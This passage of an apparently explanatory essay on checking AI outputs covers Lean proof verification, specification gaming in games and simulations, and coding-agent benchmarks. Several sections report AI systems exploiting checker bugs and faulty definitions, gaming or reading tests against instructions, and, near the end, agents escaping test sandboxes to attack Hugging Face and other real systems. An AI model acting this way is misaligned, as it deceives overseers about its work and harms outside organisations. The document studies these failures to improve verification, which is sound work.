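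The sandbox was necessary because Lean is also a programming language, so compiling a file can run code the file contains. Buzzard points out that AI-written code could in theory delete all your files. A move in Go cannot do anything like this. Proof checking therefore meets the fourth condition, that actions affect nothing outside the domain, only if the compiler runs in a sandbox.

Successful compilation is also weak evidence by itself. The software may report no errors because it never checked the proof.

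### A skill that turned out to be a bug

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two language models that write Lean proofs. The larger has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the smaller has 7 billion. DeepSeek trained them partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that passed its checking software. The larger model solved 49 problems in PutnamBench, a set of several hundred university competition problems. The smaller model apparently solved 13 that the larger had missed. The smaller model often used a function called `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts the size of a set into an ordinary number, and DeepSeek presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

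Within two days, Lean users in a forum thread, Jiang's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), had worked out what happened. Wang Jingting noticed that both example proofs DeepSeek printed used a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. The tactic searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. If it finds none, it fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean normally prints a warning.

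DeepSeek used an old version of Lean, 4.9.0, in which this warning could disappear. `Cardinal.toNat` left a technical detail of the theorem unresolved, and together with `apply?` this made the front end stop before it sent the theorem to the kernel, without printing an error or the usual warning. DeepSeek's software apparently relied on those messages, so it counted the proof as successful when neither appeared.

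One participant, Thomas Zhu, at first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind after further tests because the smaller model had introduced `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, stressed that the fault was in the front end and that the proofs had never reached the kernel. Using Lean to check which axioms a theorem depends on would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed.

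The thread also traces what happened to the scores:

| Result | First report | After checking | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model on PutnamBench | 49 solved | 47 solved | Two formal statements were much too easy |
| One category of miniF2F validation problems | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 | One proof used `apply?` |
| miniF2F test problems | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 | None |

Volunteers checked all 439 proofs that DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and found one bad proof. George Tsoukalas of PutnamBench ran the larger model's 49 proofs through a stricter checker, and they all passed. The score fell from 49 to 47 because of the two faulty statements, not the software bug. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which describes a later rival, also uses 47 for comparison.

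DeepSeek later acknowledged that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and wrote that the larger model's outputs did not show the same behaviour. But DeepSeek also removed the faulty miniF2F proof, and the larger model's score for that category fell by one. A participant in the thread took this as evidence that the larger model had used the bug at least once.

More than a year later, Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that the smaller model still produced proofs of this kind. The proofs compiled, and a text search for `sorry` found nothing, but they still depended on the placeholder. With 32 attempts per problem, an audit removed 4 proofs that the model had written in one go and 11 written with the help of a tree search. With 128 attempts, the numbers rose to 8 and 19. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference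 to the tree search itself.

DeepSeek's training rewarded proofs that passed the checker, including some bad ones, so the model could learn an exploit without being asked to. A participant in Rute's thread recommended using the safest available checker during training, despite the extra computing time, because an exploit is harder to remove once a model has learned it.

### Names that change their meaning

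An AI system often writes the definitions around a theorem as well as the proof, so a theorem that looks familiar can mean something different. In Jiang's thread, David Xu redefined Lean's square root symbol to return its input unchanged, and Lean then accepted a one-word proof that √2 = 2. The kernel was correct to accept it, because under the new definition the theorem means only that 2 = 2.

Buzzard's third question is meant to catch this. The checker needs its own copy of the statement, written with trusted definitions and with the proof left blank. A tool called SafeVerify compared such a copy of Xu's theorem with the submitted version and rejected the submission because the two differed. Lean's developers now offer a tool for the same purpose, called Comparator, which also rejects proofs that use axioms outside an approved list.

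The problem is common in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one project that year, many AI agents working together passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. Counting accepted files would have given a score nearly twice the true one.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question is whether the proof itself is valid. Checking this begins with the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms. An AI system could add a fourth that asserts the theorem, or leave in a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so a checker lists every axiom the proof depends on. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another study in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one model on one set of problems because they contained a placeholder.

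A proof with the right axioms can still exploit a bug in the kernel. This happened with the Collatz conjecture, which says that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeating a simple procedure. If the number is even, you halve it, and otherwise you multiply it by 3 and add 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with the help of AI. It contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

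de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some of the inputs without checking them. Nanoda did check those inputs, but it failed to check a name in another kind of expression. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the place where the kernel did not look.

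On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove. Anyone who has such a proof can derive both the Collatz conjecture and its opposite. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after the report. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier, but Kumar's proof had passed an older copy of Nanoda.

Two checkers written by different people rarely have the same bug, so an accidental mistake is unlikely to get past both. Using two checkers gives less protection against a system that searches for bugs. If it can test its attempts on both, it will keep whatever passes both, much as the adversaries that beat KataGo kept whatever won. Kumar thought the timing of the two bug reports was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

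### Are independent checkers worth having?

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Lean uses a lot of memory to store each complete proof so that other programs can check it. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

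Paulson also objected to how much Lean's kernel has to do. It handles nested definitions directly, and the Collatz bug was rumoured to be in that part. Isabelle, the proof assistant he works on, builds such definitions from a few simpler rules outside the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake there cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem.

Paulson published this on 30 July, and de Moura's account appeared two days later. By then OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security. The search found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught every one. That answers Paulson's first objection, although the bugs came from a deliberate search and nobody is known to have used them to pass off a false theorem. De Moura also reported that another checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because that part of it was translated from the official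 kernel. A checker translated from the kernel therefore gives less protection against the kernel's bugs.

Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel still stands, and Lean's developers are now partly acting on it by simplifying the kernel's logic and working on simpler checkers. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more faults that OpenAI's testing had found, and that an AI agent had used one of them to construct two different proofs of False.

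### Checkers with their own proofs

The more lasting response was to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, began in July 2026 with a less ambitious design, described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). The checker would justify each step in set theory as it ran, so that people could trust each proof it accepted without a proof that the checker itself was correct. The extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he abandoned it after a few weeks.

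Its successor, con-leche, has a proof that covers everything the checker could ever accept. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a structure in set theory in which they all hold. No such structure can exist for a contradiction, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. The proof covers the program as written, but the software that compiles and runs it may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug in the software that runs one is unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

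Lean has included both programs, along with nanoda and lean4lean, since October 2026. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for everyday use. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, but some AI-written projects are already much larger. One has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers will not scale to projects of a billion lines.

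Trusting con-leche's proof still requires trusting the official kernel that checked it and assuming that set theory is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Better engineering cannot remove this kind of assumption, because a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

For many theorems, though, people need to assume only that Lean's theory is consistent. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* makes this point about statements of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", such as Fermat's Last Theorem. If Lean's theory proved that theorem but it were false, some four numbers would violate it, and Lean could confirm this by arithmetic. The theory would then prove both the theorem and its negation, which is impossible if the theory is consistent.

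### Has an AI exploited a bug without being asked?

In December 2026 Breitner wrote that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. The DeepSeek case appears to contradict him. Nobody asked the model to hide a missing proof, and it found a combination of commands so obscure that Rute was unsure whether anyone had known about it.

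The DeepSeek case does not contradict Breitner's point, which was about the kernel. The front end failed to pass the proofs on, so the kernel never accepted anything false. "Try" may also be the wrong word, since DeepSeek's training rewarded any proof that passed and the model did not need a plan to deceive anyone.

Neither distinction should much reassure someone deciding whether to trust a proof. DeepSeek's software accepted bad proofs, whether or not the model meant to fool it. The 34 tasks that passed because of a shortcut in a definition raise the same concern, although a weak definition is not a bug in Lean. Breitner's remark is best read as evidence that unprompted attacks on the kernel were still rare or unknown in late 2026. People should still check proofs as if an AI system had searched for every available loophole.

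### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The proof was 17 million lines long, so no one could read it all before deciding whether to believe it.

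The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after going through Buzzard's four questions. On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published detailed results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | What people checked | Result |
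|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | 175,187 modules | No errors, and dozens of people produced the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | A separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib | Two independent tools found an exact match |
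| Is the proof valid? | Axioms used | Only the three standard ones |
| | Nanoda, on the full proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| | Con-leche, on 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| | Lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 |

The first question was unusually easy to answer here. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib before the proof appeared, so the AI system could not choose a convenient definition. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the check matched the official one byte for byte, which ruled out changes to the definitions the statement depends on.

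For the later checks, people exported the finished proof to a data file of about 62 gigabytes, which the checkers read without running any of Alpöge's code. Even if that code had contained something malicious, it could not have interfered with the checkers. Anyone could also repeat the checks with a different program.

A few checks did not pass on the first attempt. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's normal step limit, and passed when Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one type of definition in the proof, so they gave no verdict. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. These programs stopped when they reached something they could not handle, whereas DeepSeek's software had treated the absence of a reported error as a pass.

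The community announced its full confidence in the proof while still looking forward to work explaining its new ideas. Mathematicians usually come to believe a long proof by understanding it, but in this case they knew the theorem was true before they understood why.

### What a mistake can damage

If all these checks failed together, people would believe a false theorem. Other theorems might then depend on it, and a contradiction in a shared library would let anyone prove any statement. But the harm would be limited to mathematics unless someone used the theorem elsewhere, such as to certify that software was safe. Rejected proofs do even less harm. DeepSeek's larger model had 1,024 attempts at each PutnamBench problem, so the 610 problems it left unsolved account for more than 600,000 failed proofs, which only used up computing time.

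Mistakes that get past a checker are also unusually easy to undo. The complete proofs are kept, so people can run them through a corrected checker and withdraw any that no longer pass. Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers, but Gopinathan isolated the fault within three days, and only the checking software needed repair.

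## Video games and simulations: checking the score and the rules

An AI system can crash, lose or play absurdly in a video game without harming anyone outside the game. It can also win in a way that is useless to the people who set the task, because the score measures something other than what they wanted. This violates the second condition. A win can also be useless because the game program behaves differently from the rules its makers intended, which violates the third.

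### Winning a war game on points

The worry about scores is older than video games. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a machine that learns to fight a "push-button war". It would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, Wiener argued, the machine would probably win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

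Wiener based this on checkers programs that could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of training and play, often with unexpected tactics. He also warned that people might understand such a machine's plan too late to stop it, because it works much faster than they do.

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* four months later. In the 1950s he had written a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two decades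 later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he still considered Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

Samuel's reply does not answer the war game example, which does not require the machine to have a will of its own. The programmer supplies a scoring rule, and the disastrous policy follows from it. Samuel's exception for malfunctions also matters more than he suggested, because a learning system will repeat any malfunction that raises its score.

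### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a harmless version of Wiener's problem. OpenAI was training reinforcement learning agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal test of racing skill.

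The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every situation a number, its potential, and rewards the agent only for changes in that number. If the potential is the percentage of the course completed, moving from 40% to 50% earns 10 points and drifting back to 40% loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the agent earns points for the same targets each time it circles. If each of the three targets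 were worth 100 points and a circle took 10 seconds, the agent would earn 1,800 points a minute.

OpenAI suggested that the agent could instead learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone tries to finish the race. This is a form of conservative planning, so the agent would finish but might never find a faster line through a bend if no person had tried it. OpenAI also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. That approach would leave the agent freer to experiment.

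### Bugs that work like extra rules

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it. They used an evolution strategy, a method that improves a network by random variation and selection. Each round, the computer made 798 slightly altered copies of a network and had each one play the game. It then averaged the 50 best, giving more weight to higher scores, to get the starting network for the next round.

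One of the resulting players completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game should have moved on to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to almost a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the previous record as about 24,000 and reports that after decades of play, the game's original developers, who had made a different version, still did not know about the bug.

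Another player repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points from the enemy's death to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues say that a bug kept the game from counting the lost life. The two accounts call for different fixes, because the first implies that the rules reward killing an enemy too generously, and the second that the program doesn't implement its rules correctly.

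Lehman and colleagues collected many such stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one from the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures made of blocks that could swim. His simulator approximated their movements in small time steps, which worked well at ordinary speeds. With fast movements the errors added up, and some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

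A later simulator, for soft robots, saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution then favoured tiny bodies. In one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the collision. The program corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, which gave the robot energy it had not produced itself, and the robot used that energy to vibrate across the floor.

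In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a ship. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the program recorded no strain on the aircraft or its pilot.

These stories show how varied such exploits can be, but not how common they are. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions, and researchers are more likely to send in a surprise than an ordinary success.

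### Passing the tests without doing the work

The same collection includes early examples from software repair. An evolutionary program called GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the sorting program return an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

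Language models now write much of the world's new code, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do something similar. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked the same features in combination and added no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both.

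| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made from a lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |

A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In the first case, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test and printed the stored answer. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

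Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed when combined, as in the database. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, since some of it is just unfinished or incompetent work. But the result is equally misleading to someone who relies on the visible tests. The gap also grew with the size of the task, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

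Adding visible tests did not reliably help. When the researchers added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder that the agent could open, and used software to record every access. Without a warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 16.3% of tasks even after an explicit instruction not to read the folder. Another model, GLM-5.2, ran the scripts in the folder and reasoned that the instruction prohibited only reading them.

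Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that three commercial coding agents cheated far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Roth and colleagues ran four newer models on the same benchmark, and none cheated on more than 2% of problems. On another benchmark, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by writing a special case, the same four models did so on 78% to 100% of problems. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will rarely cheat on a different task.

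Small changes in wording also affect whether agents follow the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and prohibited them from writing code just to pass it. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule in 7% of cases when they worked alone. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) broke it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, so a capable model will not inevitably break it.

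### What separates a trick from a cheat

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained players for Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The best player made a hole at one side and shot the ball through it, which earned many points quickly. Most people would call this a clever trick but would call the blinking platforms in Q\*bert a cheat, although both players used only the joystick. Surprise can't explain the difference, since AlphaGo's move 37 was also surprising and isn't considered a cheat.

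Whether an unforeseen strategy is acceptable may depend on whether people value the game for itself or use it to stand for something else. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an OpenAI agent scored points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Someone who only wanted points should be delighted with this strategy, but OpenAI wanted to measure racing skill, and the agent's score was useless for that.

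Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose designers wanted it to have many ways to walk, so that it could keep moving if some of its legs broke. The designers searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination of how often the six feet touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk with all six feet in the air, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This solution was legitimate because it could help a robot with damaged feet, but it would be a cheat in a study of how feet grip the ground.

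Q\*bert is a harder case. A person who loves the game for itself may still reject the million points, because in the game they love, finishing a level leads to the next one. Valuing a game for itself makes the score the right measure, but someone still has to decide whether the real game is the program or the rules its makers intended.

Even after the rules are chosen, it may be unclear whether a strategy is fair. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin held a contest between programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One program learned to place a mark extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their own copies of the board to include the mark, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. The written rules allowed the move, but it was cheating if the contest was meant to test skill at tic-tac-toe rather than the ability to build robust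 software.

A cheat can even count as a success if the purpose is different. Feldt's controller could not land an aircraft, but it exposed a fault in the simulator, and the experience led him to propose using evolution to find software bugs. An agent that reads a reference solution ruins a test of its ability, but an employee who finds a colleague's working solution would often be right to use it. In one of Roth's tasks, Claude Opus 5 read the solution, said so in its report and offered to redo the work without it.

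### How to check a game or simulation

Before training begins, the designer should write down what the score stands for, because this can't be inferred from the score alone. For CoastRunners, it could be "finishes the course quickly". If the score stands for nothing beyond itself, the second condition holds automatically and the designer only needs to check the rules.

The next step is to look for strategies that score well but miss the purpose. For this, the designer needs a second measure that the system does not train on, such as whether the boat crossed the finish line. Zhao's hidden tests are a good model, because they check only what the specification already required. The designer shouldn't use them to choose between candidates, since the search would then favour programs that exploit the hidden tests as well.

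Someone should also watch the oddest winning runs, because a summary can hide them. The Q\*bert player that found the blinking platforms averaged 263,242 points over 30 runs, but 22 of those runs scored low. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 433,050, which was reason enough to look at individual games. Other warning signs are a sudden jump in the score and success that comes too early, as with Feldt's aircraft. In another of Lehman's examples, simulated creatures appeared to jump almost ten times higher than before. The score measured how far their lowest block rose, and watching the simulation revealed tall poles falling over and swinging that block into the air.

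An odd result may be correct. One evolved program solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than its designers thought possible. They suspected a bug, but the program passed when they tested it on every possible input. If a run is a cheat, the designer should hide it from other agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the shared record, nearly always with a label marking it as rejected.

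The last step is to compare the program with the written rules. A designer can turn a rule such as "completing a level starts the next one" into an automatic check that stops the game when the program breaks it. In a physics simulation, the designer can repeat a winning run with much shorter time steps. A swimming stroke that depends on calculation errors should then slow down, while a real one should work about as well as before. Repeating the run in a second, separately written simulator gives further protection, as independent checkers do for proofs.

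After each repair, the designer has to train the system again and repeat the checks, because the next strategy may exploit a different fault. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first results put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

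## Checking that actions stay inside the computer

Only a logical game strictly meets the fourth condition, that actions affect nothing outside the domain. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real chess game that the rules of chess do not mention. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent seem to have cheated. A very capable program might use badly designed circuits as a radio, connect to a nearby wireless network and build a smarter agent on the internet.

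Because real things are so entangled with one another, Arbital concludes that people should doubt that they can foresee the strategies of almost any superintelligence, a system far more capable than they are. This doubt applies to any such system with more options than a machine that only reports whether formal statements have proofs.

### Links that a system can use

According to a reply on the same page, throwing a pebble on Earth changes the pebble's gravitational pull on the Moon, but this link seems harmless because no AI system could isolate an effect it could control.

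The gravity of a 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon by about 5 × 10⁻²⁹ metres per second squared, which would move it by much less than the width of an atom in a year. Throwing the pebble a few metres changes that pull by less than a millionth. But a small effect can still be useful, as when a receiver amplifies a faint radio signal. A system can use a link if it can vary the signal and something outside responds in a way the system can predict or learn.

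The calculation in the first section can allow for weak links. Let e describe the outside world only in the detail that people care about. Suppose that, for a given e, nothing the system does can change the probability of any outside event by more than ε in one step. Over T steps these differences add up to at most T × ε, so the average of h(e) differs between any two policies by at most

T × ε × H,

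where H is the difference in value between the best and worst outside outcomes. If ε is one in a billion and a game lasts 150 moves, the difference is at most 0.00000015 × H. But 29 million games of that length, as many as the larger AlphaGo Zero played in training, contain more than 4 billion moves. The limit is then larger than H and guarantees nothing. The designer also has to choose an ε that holds for every action the system might find.

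Arbital warns that anyone who builds an agent because they think they have found a harmless exception is violating the "Omni Test", the idea that a design should stay safe even if the system suddenly knew everything and could do anything. The test seems too strict for a Go program whose abilities its makers understand, but is a sensible precaution for a system whose abilities nobody has fully measured.

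### Why AlphaGo stayed inside the game

AlphaGo's only output was its next move, which a person played by hand. Choosing one of 361 points conveys about 8.5 bits of information, so 75 moves convey about 640 bits, enough for 80 characters of text. In principle, a program that chose moves without regard to winning could have used them to send a bribe offer to someone who knew the code.

AlphaGo never had to reject a plan to distract Lee Sedol, because it could not represent one. It had no model of people or computers. Its networks evaluated only board positions, and its search considered only legal moves. AlphaGo was therefore safe partly because of how it was built, and a different program playing Go might not have been safe.

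A system's ignorance of its surroundings doesn't reliably stop it from affecting them. The program that won at unbounded tic-tac-toe by exhausting its opponents' memory could only output legal moves. It didn't need to know what memory was, because it learned to repeat whatever won. Trial and error can find a connection between a system's moves and its surroundings that the system has no concept of, as long as using that connection raises the score.

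Something similar could in theory happen to a Go program. Searching ahead uses a lot of memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may close another program to free some. If certain positions made the search use enough memory to trigger this, the Go program would then have more memory for searching, play better and win more often, so training would reinforce the moves that lead to those positions. The Go program would be shutting down other people's software even though it contains no representation of that software. A firm memory limit would prevent this, but a proof that the game software accepts only legal moves would not, because the operating system manages the memory.

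### The same game with a different player

A general language-model agent was trained on text about people, operating systems and chess programs. Its output may include commands to the computer as well as chess moves. If the agent can edit the file that stores the position, it can also win by changing that file. A designer can restrict the agent to legal moves, but this doesn't remove what it has learned, including that a person may be watching those moves.

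Language models sometimes cheat on coding tests, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found similar behaviour in models from all the leading AI companies. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason increased it substantially, and so did letting them reason for longer, so a designer who gives an agent more time to think should expect it to find more ways around the rules. Standard countermeasures applied while the models were running did not eliminate the behaviour, though in most of the test environments at least one model rarely cheated.

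### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security test. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. About 1,200 agents used the store to post messages to one another, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models and data.

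In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Agents whose task was impossible were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

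Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret data for any task. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the data, so they set out to fool a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

This explains much of the attack. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, assigned these motives. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them in detail, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

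A mistaken belief that they were in a simulation does not seem to explain what the agents did. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues sampled for this question, agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond the task, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent called what it had found a "massive real" security breach. Another refused to take part, which was rare. A third continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

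OpenAI could have found the faulty seal earlier. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the software store, where agents were already leaving messages. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the store and restarted its experiments on 7 July. The switch erased the old messages, but agents could still see one another's activity, and they were communicating again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by its own account, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

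### Real systems that Claude called simulated

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. The models had a similar task, to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

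In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

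The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful code in a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed the code. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real.

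Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. When one line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

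These experiments are good evidence that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation did not drive its actions, but they don't establish that it was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and found only weak hints of hidden doubt when it used tools to read the model's internal activity.

The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica and attacked several systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. This may have been chance, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Across all the incidents, Anthropic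 found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to conceal anything.

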